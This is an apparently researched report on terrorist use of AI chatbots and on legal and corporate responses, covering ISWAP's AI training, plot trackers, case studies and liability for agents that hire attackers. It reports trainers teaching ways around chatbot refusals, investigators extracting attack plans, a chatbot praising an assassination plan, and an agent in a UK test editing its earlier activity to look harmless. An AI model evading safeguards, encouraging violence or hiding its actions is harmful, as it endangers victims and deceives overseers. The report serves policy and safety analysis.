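Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to camps in Nigeria between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected ISWAP commanders how to use AI. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers used a projector and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts. Hall expected AI to reduce terrorists' need for human trainers, but ISWAP relied on human trainers to learn how to use it.

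The trainers also taught ways around chatbots' refusals and gave further help when a chatbot still wouldn't answer. Like GAO's investigators, the group kept trying after a refusal instead of stopping at a single question. "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," one former member told Juelich, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Others told her that the chatbots sometimes refused, so the first man was probably exaggerating or had heard only about the successes.

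Juelich wrote that users had got around "some safeguards". Nearly all the accounts concern models from 2024 or earlier, and she doesn't claim that the group's methods would work on the latest chatbots.

### The motorcycle jump

ISWAP fighters often attack army bases on motorcycles, and the army has dug trenches to stop them. After a trench stopped one assault, commanders asked a chatbot how to jump across. A former member said they got the idea from a film. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), a summary that cites Juelich's report, 18 fighters reportedly died while practising and eight mastered the jump. The fighters reportedly cleared the trenches in a later attack.

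If nobody else took part in the training, 18 of 26 people died. This episode doesn't fit the former fighter's claim to Juelich that AI spared the group deadly trial and error. The chatbot may have given bad advice, or good advice about a stunt that is very dangerous however well someone explains it. The fighters might have done just as badly with a stunt rider's video.

The database's editor thinks the later attack was probably an assault on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024. A Nigerian news report from the time, mainly about the state governor praising the army for defeating the attackers, says that fighters crossed the trenches there but doesn't mention AI. If the editor has the right battle, there is some independent evidence that the jump worked, but none about where the technique came from. The attack still seems to have failed.

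There is also almost no sensible way to refuse a request about jumping a motorcycle over a gap, because most people who ask are interested in motorcycles. Juelich accepts this, but she told the news agency AFP that bombs are different and that safeguards should have stopped the requests about them.

### How much the former members could know

Premium Times reviewed the 93-page report in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* and found that nobody could independently verify many of its central claims. The report contains no records from AI companies and no forensic evidence from phones or laptops. Juelich acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims because of the group's secrecy.

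OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded by talking about their safeguards. None said whether it had found and closed the group's accounts, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.com. A company could resolve much of the uncertainty by matching some of the accounts to these stories, though it might have trouble finding the accounts if the trainers had disguised their location.

There are good reasons to believe the basic account. Juelich had been studying the group for almost a decade, which gave her contacts and probably made her harder to fool. Members of rival factions described similar units and training. She also interviewed people about twice on average, so she could notice contradictions, although a repeat interview with the same person isn't independent confirmation.

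The details are less certain. Former members may exaggerate to interest a researcher, or play down what they did themselves. They may also repeat stories they heard from others, especially in a group where few people used the chatbots. She could interview only former members who were willing to talk. The most skilled users may still be in the group, and commanders who tried AI and thought it useless might have had less to tell her.

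Even honest witnesses with good memories often can't tell what caused an improvement. One former ISWAP member said that the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and once lost 60 of them, but learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. If the group kept losing 30 percent of its fighters, it would lose six out of 20, so deaths per attack would fall by 90 percent even if the new tactics were no better. To judge the advice, we would need to know what the smaller attacks achieved. Rebels used small units long before AI, and a group that had been fighting since 2009 might have worked this out for itself.

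Former members said that AI had helped make their bombs more powerful, but the bomb-makers were also gaining experience, and the foreign visitors may have taught them other things. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't otherwise have carried out.

Boko Haram was already very effective at killing people before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Premium Times puts the death toll of the group's insurgency at more than 35,000 over 17 years. If AI made such a group modestly more effective, many more people could die. The change would also be hard to detect, because the death toll varies from year to year for many other reasons.

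Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews supported his own research. He calls AI a "force multiplier". He thinks it is unlikely to lead to new kinds of attack or weapon, but could make terrorist groups much more dangerous by making their existing methods work better. That fits most of what the former members described, as well as the weapons terrorists usually use. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group that relies on existing weapons can still benefit from AI that helps repair them.

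In March 2026, before Juelich's report came out, Luca Righetti and a co-author at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged AI's contribution to the misuse of explosives unclear but probably limited, according to Actualno.com. Juelich's interviews are a reason to take the risk more seriously, but they don't contradict that judgement, because they don't measure AI's contribution either.

In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (December 2026), Juelich expects other groups to follow Boko Haram. This is plausible because the people who trained ISWAP can also train other Islamic State affiliates, just as jihadists have long shared their knowledge of weapons and drones.

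### Plots in Europe and North America

In Nigeria, an armed group already at war began using AI. Most plots in Europe and North America involve one person or a few, who have less training and fewer weapons. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova studied these plots in ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published on 28 October 2026.

They counted at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, and analysed twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. At least one of the twelve presumably falls outside the period or region of the first count. They left out people who used AI only to make or spread propaganda, because they wanted to know whether AI helped people prepare attacks. Their most recent example is a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning to attack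 a school. Police allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", which could mean anything from one question to a complete plan.

Eleven plots is not many. The European Union alone recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including those that failed or that police foiled, according to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026). Eleven is about a quarter of that total, and the plots ICCT counted were spread over two continents and nearly 22 months.

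The share of attackers who use chatbots may be larger than ICCT's count shows, because ICCT can count a plot only if police looked for AI use, found it and made it public. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on his own computer and then destroyed the computer would probably never appear in the count. Police may also have no reason to mention a chatbot if prosecutors can convict someone without that evidence.

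Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber found a significant increase in known plots involving commercial AI tools during 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. The increase may only reflect the wider use of chatbots, and police also had more reason by then to search for chatbot conversations.

Comparing success rates would be more useful, but twelve plots are too few for a reliable comparison. About half of the EU's attacks in 2025 failed or were foiled. If attackers who used AI succeeded much more often than the others, that would suggest AI was helping. But if six of the twelve plots had been stopped, the true share stopped could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.

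Even with hundreds of plots, it would also be hard to tell how much chatbots help, because the people who use them may differ from those who don't. If users are younger and less experienced, they might fail more often despite getting useful help. But skilled attackers may be better at getting answers, and they would have been more likely to succeed anyway. Police also usually learn more about a plot when they catch the suspect alive with his phone, so the known cases may include too many failures.

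Researchers can also overstate a finding when they cite it. ICCT writes that Juelich's study shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails", but Juelich wrote only that they had got past some.

### More than 70 deaths "linked to" AI

The figure news coverage cites most often comes from an incident tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism. By 1 July 2026 the tracker listed more than 30 public cases in which, according to the organisation, AI had acted as an "operational assistant". These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to" more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so some of the attackers had no political cause.

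News outlets have turned that link into a stronger claim. After Britain's inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders discussed the tracker in November, Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* said AI had directly assisted extremists, "resulting in" more than 70 deaths. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* says in its Czech headline that the deaths are confirmed, though the article's own summary attributes the link to Tech Against Terrorism. The deaths may well be confirmed, but nobody has confirmed that AI caused them.

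An attack can be linked to AI merely because the attacker asked a chatbot about it. The link is stronger if he used the answer in the attack. But AI added to the death toll only if the attack would otherwise have failed, killed fewer people or never taken place.

The deadliest case described at the inquiry was the car bomb that exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. It killed at least a dozen people, presumably about a sixth of the tracker's deaths. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) quotes Tech Against Terrorism's description, in which the "in-house engineer" of an al-Qaeda-aligned group had researched explosives using ChatGPT and YouTube. If that links the deaths to ChatGPT, it also links them to YouTube. As an engineer, he might have managed with only one of them, or with neither. Or ChatGPT might have explained something that he couldn't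 follow in a video, which would make it far more important than the description suggests. To find out, investigators would need his search history and ChatGPT conversations in chronological order.

The number of deaths AI is responsible for depends on what would have happened without it. If each attack in the tracker had a 90 percent chance of killing the same number of people without AI, and otherwise would have killed nobody, AI would be responsible for about seven of 70 deaths on average. If the chance was 50 percent, it would be responsible for 35. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

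Official registers don't necessarily show how much AI helped an attacker. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an apparently software-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, calls AI's role "pivotal" because it provided information that facilitated the harm. By that standard, a chemistry textbook would have a pivotal role in any bombing if the bomb-maker had read it. The standard may be reasonable for deciding what to put in a register, but it doesn't measure how much AI contributed.

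Brian Fishman, who works on strategic risks at OpenAI, told the inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT wasn't surprising, since it is by far the most widely used chatbot. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound, within limits. If a third of all people used chatbots to look things up, about 30 out of 90 attackers would have done so even if it gave them no advantage. Almost every modern attacker can be linked to a mobile phone in the same way. But this argument doesn't show that the answers were harmless, because an attacker who used ChatGPT only because it was popular could still have learned something he badly needed.

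The tracker could also understate AI's effect, because it contains only public cases. But it lists harmful uses, so it leaves out would-be attackers whom a chatbot discouraged or misled, and those cases are much harder to find.

### Las Vegas and Pirkkala without the chatbot

Two of the tracker's cases show how much AI's role in an attack can vary. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and the truck exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries.

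Las Vegas police said within a week that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. The sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

Without ChatGPT, Livelsberger would still have had military training, firearms, money for the materials and a willingness to die. Of the obstacles described earlier, only information remained, and he could probably have found it with a search engine. He would most likely have caused the same explosion, perhaps after a few more hours of research. ChatGPT may have solved a specific problem that would have stopped him, but neither the police nor OpenAI described one.

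The small number of injuries also doesn't show that ChatGPT's advice was poor, because Livelsberger may not have been trying to kill anyone else. He left notes calling the explosion a "wake-up call", and the FBI said it appeared to be a suicide.

In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. The inquiry heard an allegation that ChatGPT had supplied a map of a school campus after the boy had researched school violence. If it was a map of his own school, he can hardly have learned much from it, because he already knew the building. He also needed no technical advice to use a knife. On that evidence, the stabbing would almost certainly have happened without the chatbot.

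Any encouragement the boy got from a chatbot may matter more than the map, though. An EU document describes a "manifesto" that he allegedly shared in WhatsApp groups, in which he wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". If a chatbot had helped him write it, or had responded approvingly for weeks while he talked about violence, it could have strengthened his resolve. The full conversations might support that idea, or they might show that, like Chail, he had made up his mind before they began.

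The boy allegedly sought a human audience too, recording the attack on Snapchat and asking people on social media to save the video for him until his release. Bartjan Wegter, the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, told the Associated Press that such attackers want status in online communities. A chatbot can't give them that status among their peers, even if it praises them.

Europol doesn't keep figures on what officials call nihilistic violent extremism, or violence for its own sake, because definitions differ and some of it counts as ordinary crime. If a tracker counts an attack of this kind, such as Pirkkala, among its AI cases, there is no official total to compare it with.

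### Whether any plot used AI to hire people

None of the plots described here used AI to hire or pay an attacker. Boko Haram's AI units advised commanders, who gave the orders, and the only payments mentioned were for chatbot subscriptions. Livelsberger and the boy in Pirkkala acted alone, and the Delhi group had its own members.

The Korea Times reports that, according to Europol, criminals use AI-powered bots and apps, along with deepfakes and memes, to spread propaganda, recruit people and prepare attacks. A bot that exchanges messages with possible recruits would be doing part of an organiser's job. But the report doesn't name a plot in which this happened, or say whether anyone committed violence because a bot had approached them. It also lists the bots alongside memes, which suggests that many of them only spread material.

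It isn't surprising that armed groups haven't used AI to hire attackers, since they already have members who will fight on a commander's orders. A lone attacker has usually decided to commit the violence himself. An AI recruiter would be most useful to those who pay others to commit violence, such as the gangs and intelligence services that recruit through messaging apps. ICCT and Tech Against Terrorism looked for attackers who had used AI as a helper, so their lists are not the most likely place to find a case of AI hiring someone.

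Police could also miss a case in which software hired someone to commit violence. A teenager hired this way might truthfully tell them that he had never met his employer and knew only an account name, which is what recruits of human gangs already say. Unless investigators obtained the account's records, they would treat the case as ordinary violence for hire. No public evidence so far suggests that software ran any of the accounts Europol has linked to violence for hire.

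## Who would be criminally responsible

Suppose a shop owner gives an AI agent a goal and a budget, and the agent hires a photographer, a driver and an attacker. The photographer takes pictures of a rival shopkeeper leaving work, the driver takes the attacker across town, and the attacker beats the rival, who survives with serious injuries. Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, so each person's guilt depends mostly on what they knew and intended.

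Criminal responsibility depends mostly on what the owner told the AI agent to do. A court can convict him under existing law if he told it to have a rival beaten, but he may have committed no crime if he only told it to raise his sales.

The main rules are similar in England and the United States. American states prosecute most violent crime under their own laws, so the federal statutes below are only examples.

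| Rule | England and Wales | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Using an innocent agent | Common law: the person behind the act is guilty of it | 18 U.S.C. § 2(b): wilfully causing someone else to do the act |
| Helping or encouraging a crime that happens | Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, section 8 | 18 U.S.C. § 2(a) |
| Soliciting a crime, even if it never happens | Serious Crime Act 2007, sections 44 to 46 | 18 U.S.C. § 373, for violent felonies |
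| Murder for hire | No separate offence, but soliciting any murder carries up to life in prison | 18 U.S.C. § 1958 |
| Supporting terrorism | Terrorism Act 2006, section 5 | 18 U.S.C. §§ 2339A and 2339B |

### The hired people

An attacker who chose to beat someone is guilty whatever the AI's owner wanted, and it is no defence that the offer came from software. As Krook points out, a court can convict the person who did the act even if it can't convict whoever gave him the task. An English court could also convict a fourteen-year-old attacker, because criminal responsibility in England begins at ten.

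The driver is an accessory if he knew what the journey was for and meant to help. English courts require him to have known the essential facts of the crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court required a helper to have known early enough to walk away. A driver who strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty, because courts in both countries can treat that as knowledge. But he isn't an accessory just because a more careful person would have asked.

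The photographer has committed no crime if she believed the job was harmless. Strictly, an innocent agent is someone who unknowingly carries out the criminal act itself, so the term fits her only loosely. In the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and, not knowing it was poisoned, handed the rest to their daughter, who died. The husband was guilty of murder and the wife wasn't. If the two women who killed Kim Jong-nam thought they were filming a prank, they were innocent agents too.

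Under this doctrine, the person who set up the deception is normally guilty of the crime. If software set up the deception without anyone telling it to, the doctrine doesn't work, because there is no such person.

### A user who orders the attack

If the agent's owner ordered the beating, English law can punish him as if he had carried it out himself, even if the attacker has never heard of him. But he can't have conspired with the agent. Hall (2025), Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that "a human being cannot conspire with a chatbot or encourage a chatbot."

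This apparent loophole makes little difference once the agent has contacted the attacker. A court would probably treat the agent as a way of sending a message, so the owner would have solicited the attacker through it.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish when a man orders a murder from an AI that refuses. No person receives his offer, unlike the orders placed on the fake murder websites, which went to a human fraudster. It is therefore unclear whether he has solicited anyone under English law, though prosecutors could argue that he attempted to. The American murder-for-hire statute may fit better because it covers anyone who uses the internet intending that someone commit murder for pay.

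Terrorism law avoids most of this difficulty. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, any preparation is a crime if the person intends to commit terrorism or help someone else commit it. Hall thinks using generative AI with that intent is enough to commit the offence. Even without that intent, possessing information designed to be of practical help to a terrorist can be a crime. However, Hall found that the offence of receiving terrorist training probably doesn't cover someone who teaches himself with an ordinary chatbot, because no person has trained him.

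American law makes it a crime to provide "material support", such as money, training or other services, knowing or intending that it will be used for terrorism. It is also a crime to knowingly support a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist. Someone hired to run a harmless errand could therefore be committing a crime if they knew it was for such a group, but not if they thought they were working for a marketing company.

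**When the agent goes further than the order.** If the rival dies from the beating, the owner could be guilty of murder in England, because intending serious injury is enough. His guilt is harder to prove if the agent arranges a different crime, such as a fire. Krook says the owner would be guilty if he had foreseen that crime as a possible result. But that rule comes from a 1985 decision that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so a user may be liable for less than Krook suggests. If someone died in the fire, the owner could still be guilty of manslaughter.

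Krook makes the opposite mistake about crimes that never happen, writing that people who assisted the plan would be immune unless they had encouraged it. He cites a Law Commission report from 2006, but under the Serious Crime Act 2007, intentional assistance can be a crime even if nobody goes on to commit the offence. Hall says prosecutors rarely use the Act because it is too complicated, and he wants Parliament to simplify it.

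### If the chatbot had been a person

A few words of encouragement can make someone an accessory. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), which gives the example of a husband who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and replies "oh goody". That reply would be enough to make him an accessory if he meant it.

Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, the companion he created on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin, and the chatbot praised his plan. Three days before he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him.

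If a woman had typed those messages to encourage Chail, she would probably have been an accessory. An accessory doesn't have to have caused the crime, so it wouldn't have mattered that he already had his plan. The judge noted in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) that Chail had bought the crossbow three weeks before he joined Replika.

But prosecutors would have to prove that she took him seriously and meant to encourage him, and she could say she thought it was role play. She could also point out that when Chail said he would probably die, Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. He later told police that remembering this made him give himself up.

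The published remarks of the judge, Hilliard, do not include a finding that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, although Krook says he made one and other accounts make similar claims. One psychiatrist thought Chail was especially vulnerable to encouragement, and another thought the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions. Hilliard gave weight to Chail's delusion that he would join Sarai after death. But when he described how the chatbot's words affected what Chail did, he said that Chail remembered the message about living "and so he abandoned his plan".

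Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five on licence. If Sarai had been a person rather than a chatbot, she might have been tried with him. The company behind the chatbot would have been in a different position, because nobody there appears to have known about the conversation or intended it to lead to violence.

### The developer and the marketplace

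Hall concluded that people who build AI mostly could not be guilty of terrorism offences. Those offences do already cover someone who makes a model to help terrorists plan attacks. In most cases, they also cover someone who has a model specially adapted to give attack instructions, even without proof that the person wanted an attack. But he thinks a company that releases a general-purpose model with weak safeguards is too remote from any eventual attack to be guilty, much like a company that makes knives.

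He gives the example of Darren Osborne, who was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs and murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017. The BBC was not responsible for the murder. Unlike a documentary, a chatbot can respond to a particular user's plan, but that doesn't mean anyone at the company knows about the plan.

English law sometimes requires people to deal with a danger they created, such as a fire started by a dropped cigarette. Hall doubts that this duty would require an AI developer to act after learning of misuse. A narrower duty requires people to report terrorism. In principle, a British employee who read a user's plan for an attack and told nobody could face the same charge that sent Ashton Evans to prison after the London warehouse fire. There is no similar duty to report a planned beating unconnected to terrorism.

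The marketplace in the shop owner's case would also be hard to convict if it didn't know what the jobs were for. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court decided that social media companies hadn't aided an Islamic State attack merely by hosting and recommending the group's content. But a site like RentAHuman also handles the payment. That could matter a great deal in Britain, where it is a crime to help make money available with reasonable cause to suspect that it may be used for terrorism, even without actually suspecting it. If staff had seen a clear warning about a job and still paid for it, saying they hadn't thought about it would be a poor defence.

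### When nobody intended the violence

Now suppose the owner asked only for higher sales. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for harm caused by a machine whose behaviour its makers couldn't predict or control. In *Crimes without criminals* (2025), Nerantzi and Sartor call the criminal version "hard AI crime", meaning harm that no person planned or could foresee.

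Krook thinks the gap in criminal responsibility is large. He considers five scenarios, each with a user, a developer, an AI and a hired person, which makes 20 possible defendants. Only one is clearly liable, he finds, while ten might be and nine aren't. But five of the nine are the AI itself. Another is a user nobody can identify, who is still guilty if he ordered the crime, whether or not the police can find him. Krook also counts each innocent party as part of the gap, though a crime may really have one guilty party and three innocent ones.

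For violence, the gap in criminal responsibility is usually partial, because there is normally an attacker to convict. But nobody may be responsible for the AI system that hired him. If the system can easily replace him, sending him to prison won't prevent the next attack.

An owner who was reckless, meaning he knowingly took an unreasonable risk, may be easier to convict if the agent deceived the attacker than if the attacker knew what he was doing. The owner might seem clearly reckless if he left the agent running after it had threatened people. But in English law, an informed adult's free choice usually breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), for example, a drug supplier hadn't caused the death of a man who chose to inject himself. By the same reasoning, the owner didn't cause injuries that an informed attacker chose to inflict, and he could be an accessory only if he intended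 to help.

Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is even less useful to prosecutors if the victim survives, because England has no general crime of negligently injuring someone. A death could lead to a manslaughter charge, but only if the user was very seriously careless despite an obvious risk of death. Many American states also have an offence of reckless endangerment, which punishes creating a danger and may fit the user's conduct better. Existing law therefore covers some careless users but not others, and it doesn't cover a careful user whose agent does something nobody expected.

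### Krook's remedies

Krook wants users and hired people to be strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of intent or carelessness, when the risk is common knowledge. He models the rule for users on Britain's Animals Act 1971, but that Act only makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay compensation for the harm it does and doesn't send the keeper to prison.

The proposal also works poorly for an agent's first unexpected crime, the very case that creates the gap in responsibility. Krook accepts that a user might have no way of knowing an agent was dangerous if it had never behaved dangerously before. Convicting that user would punish someone who did nothing wrong. Requiring that he knew of the danger would avoid this but add little to the law, since a user who knew was probably reckless anyway.

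Strict liability would be even harsher on hired people. Krook notes that the police would have a strong incentive to hold them responsible when the user is anonymous. The photographer could go to prison for a ten-dollar job while the person who profited stayed hidden. Krook's suggestion of requiring hired people to take reasonable care is fairer. Someone whom an AI asks to accept a huge transfer of money should ask why, but someone asked to photograph a street has no such reason to be suspicious.

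He also considers making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. He recognises that this could catch researchers and others with good reasons for doing so. The government investigators who got attack plans out of four chatbots would need an exemption. The offence would be more reasonable if it required intent to commit a serious crime. It could then cover someone who repeatedly tried to get an AI to arrange a murder but never reached a human being. But it wouldn't cover someone who used an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else had removed, unless the law also banned using such a model with that intent.

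Krook proposes holding developers strictly liable for large-scale harm to the public, as with chemical companies that pollute rivers. This would give developers a strong reason to be careful. But he acknowledges that researchers have not eliminated these weaknesses in over twenty years of work, so even a very careful company might be unable to comply.

Hall also warns that a broad, badly written offence could criminalise every AI developer, or a company that sells word processors. A developer with millions of users may be virtually certain that somebody will misuse its model, and criminal law can treat virtual certainty as intent. Hall also worries that fear of prosecution would drive talented people out of Britain, while many of the worst offenders would be abroad and out of reach.

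Krook's other idea for developers is more promising because it still requires fault. Australian courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, without identifying one guilty executive. If a company released an agent that could hire people without testing whether the agent would arrange an assault, prosecutors could use that as evidence of recklessness. The leading case, from 2024, concerned consumer protection, so extending the approach to violent crime would be a large step.

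Hall prefers a narrower offence modelled on the law against hacking tools, which applies to people who make or supply a tool even if nobody has used it. He would aim it at programs designed to stir up racial, religious or similar hatred, because it would be very hard to prove that someone designed a chatbot specifically to produce illegal terrorist content. The same approach could cover an agent built to recruit attackers without covering general-purpose agents.

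Hall has become more cautious about new laws. In an earlier newspaper article, he called for laws to deal with chatbots that radicalise people, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. In his 2025 report, he called this the hardest legal problem, but said he knew of no chatbot designed for the purpose and found little evidence that new laws were needed. He still thinks that "slow law lags behind fast tech" (Hall 2026, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*). His term ended in November 2026, and his successor, Rupert Jones, will now decide how much of this to pursue.

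### Punishing or deterring the AI

Krook rejects the idea of punishing AI systems. If a court shuts down one copy of an agent, its user can start another. If it shuts down the whole model, millions of people lose a system that worked properly for them. An AI has no body to imprison and, in Krook's view, feels no guilt. He is more sympathetic to a proposal to group each user's agents into a kind of company that has its own money and that a court could fine or bankrupt. But he thinks this leaves gaps and that the law must still be able to hold users responsible. A fine could also have little effect if the agents had already spent the money hiring people.

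Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, agree that no one can meaningfully blame an AI, but they argue that it can still be deterred. They want a system separate from criminal law, based on the economic theory of crime. An AI that treats sanctions as costs would avoid a crime if

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *S* is the size of the sanction and *G* is the gain from the crime. If hurting a rival would earn £10,000 and the chance of being caught was 5 percent, the sanction would have to be worth more than £200,000 to the agent.

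This might work for an AI that trades shares, the paper's example, but it suits violence poorly. An agent that could reduce its chance of being caught to 1 percent would go ahead unless the sanction exceeded £1 million, so it would have a reason to hide its actions. The Mythos 5 agent in the UK test had no such incentive, yet it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A very large sanction could also make the agent refuse lawful jobs with a tiny risk of going wrong. Today's agents may not weigh sanctions this neatly anyway. It would be safer to build an agent that treats violence as forbidden, whatever the expected sanction or gain.

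A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law would combine deterrence with human responsibility by building a legal compliance mechanism into the agent and punishing only people who left it out or delegated carelessly. A shop owner who gave an agent without the mechanism a large budget and never checked its purchases could be guilty, while one who used an agent with the mechanism and checked its spending would not be.

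This would avoid punishing blameless people, but courts would have to decide how much checking is enough. An agent may make hundreds of decisions for one task, and Krook warns that people who supervise AI tend to come to trust it too much. An owner could approve every payment without noticing that one was for the beating, especially if the agent had described it as a delivery.

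## How companies and governments deal with the risk

Prosecution usually comes after an attack, but AI companies and governments can act earlier by making a system refuse a request, reporting a user to the police or checking who is hiring whom. So far they have written their most detailed rules for catastrophes such as a biological attack. Bombings, shootings and paid beatings mostly fall under general bans on violence, which each company enforces as it thinks best.

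### Which dangers have thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework for severe risks that sets capability thresholds, meaning dangerous things a model might become able to do. If a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and improve AI itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February and has revised it three times since, most recently in May, when it changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon.

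In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic has promised to keep certain protections on any model that reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations for dangerous material, but the promise doesn't cover requests about petrol bombs.

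The companies' usage policies, the rules that customers accept, cover conventional terrorism. All three companies prohibit terrorist use and can enforce this with ordinary safeguards such as filters and account bans. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's blocking and monitoring of released models.

Heath (2026) compared the three companies' frameworks in *Closing the Gap*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), and found that none has a separate category for terrorism. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might want weapons of mass destruction.

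The companies do some testing outside the frameworks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on extremist content, and Anthropic included extremism in its tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Heath found nothing similar in Google's report on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined extremism in their reports, so an outsider can't tell whether the tests covered someone planning to burn down a warehouse. A bad result also doesn't have to delay a release, because no threshold in the frameworks depends on these tests.

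Hired violence has no category of its own either, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, seems to cover part of it. Its "loss of control" category includes anything a model does autonomously that would be murder or assault if a person did it. That would seem to include an AI having someone killed on its own initiative, but probably not an AI arranging a killing for its user, because it would be doing what the user wanted.

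But the framework covers severe harm, and its example is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A paid stabbing does far less harm than that. OpenAI's levels for loss of control measure how well a model works alone and avoids detection. They don't mention hiring people, and the company calls most of them exploratory.

OpenAI's framework has a good way of measuring uplift for biological and chemical weapons. It compares the help a beginner gets from a model with what they could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the test doesn't become easier to pass each year. The framework has no such comparison for ordinary bombs.

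### Whether terrorism needs a threshold of its own

Heath argues that because the frameworks have no category for terrorism, nobody has to test for it regularly, and government AI institutes have no staff or money set aside for it. He wants them to add the category, require regular testing, and provide dedicated staff and money. He also wants a system for companies and governments to tell each other how terrorists are misusing AI.

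The existing system for sharing information mostly deals with propaganda. Nearly all the leading AI companies, or their parent companies, belong to GIFCT, an industry coalition against terrorist use of the internet. Members share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos so that others can recognise them. These fingerprints may not match a newly generated video, and they don't cover private conversations about bombs. A GIFCT working group drew up good practice for AI products (GIFCT, 2025), but Heath thinks the coalition also needs to share patterns of misuse.

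Heath runs a start-up that turns safety tests into governance advice, and he tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could benefit if companies took his advice. Tech Against Terrorism also wants developers to treat terrorist misuse as a distinct category and test for it before release, and it has offered to help them do so. These interests are a reason to look closely at the case against the argument, though they don't make the argument wrong.

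OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Conventional terrorism is plausible, its deaths cannot be undone, and some attacks, such as the one in Nice, are severe. It is harder to show that the risk is "net new", because terrorists made bombs long before chatbots existed and sceptics doubt that AI makes them much more dangerous.

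A capability threshold works best as a warning about something models can't do yet. The leading models can already explain a lot about explosives, so models would have crossed a threshold for that knowledge long ago, and every new one would cross it again. Companies can also learn from a failed safeguard after a conventional attack, terrible as that is, but after a pandemic it might be too late.

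This is a good argument against a capability threshold for conventional terrorism, but a company could still set a threshold for how easily its safeguards fail. For example, it could hold back a model if skilled testers could get a workable bombing plan from it within a day. Both chatbots that GAO tested on a bombing would have failed that test.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework as Astra approached the critical level for hacking. She puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. Because hacking prompted the rewrite, the new framework may do nothing about terrorism.

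### The Tumbler Ridge account

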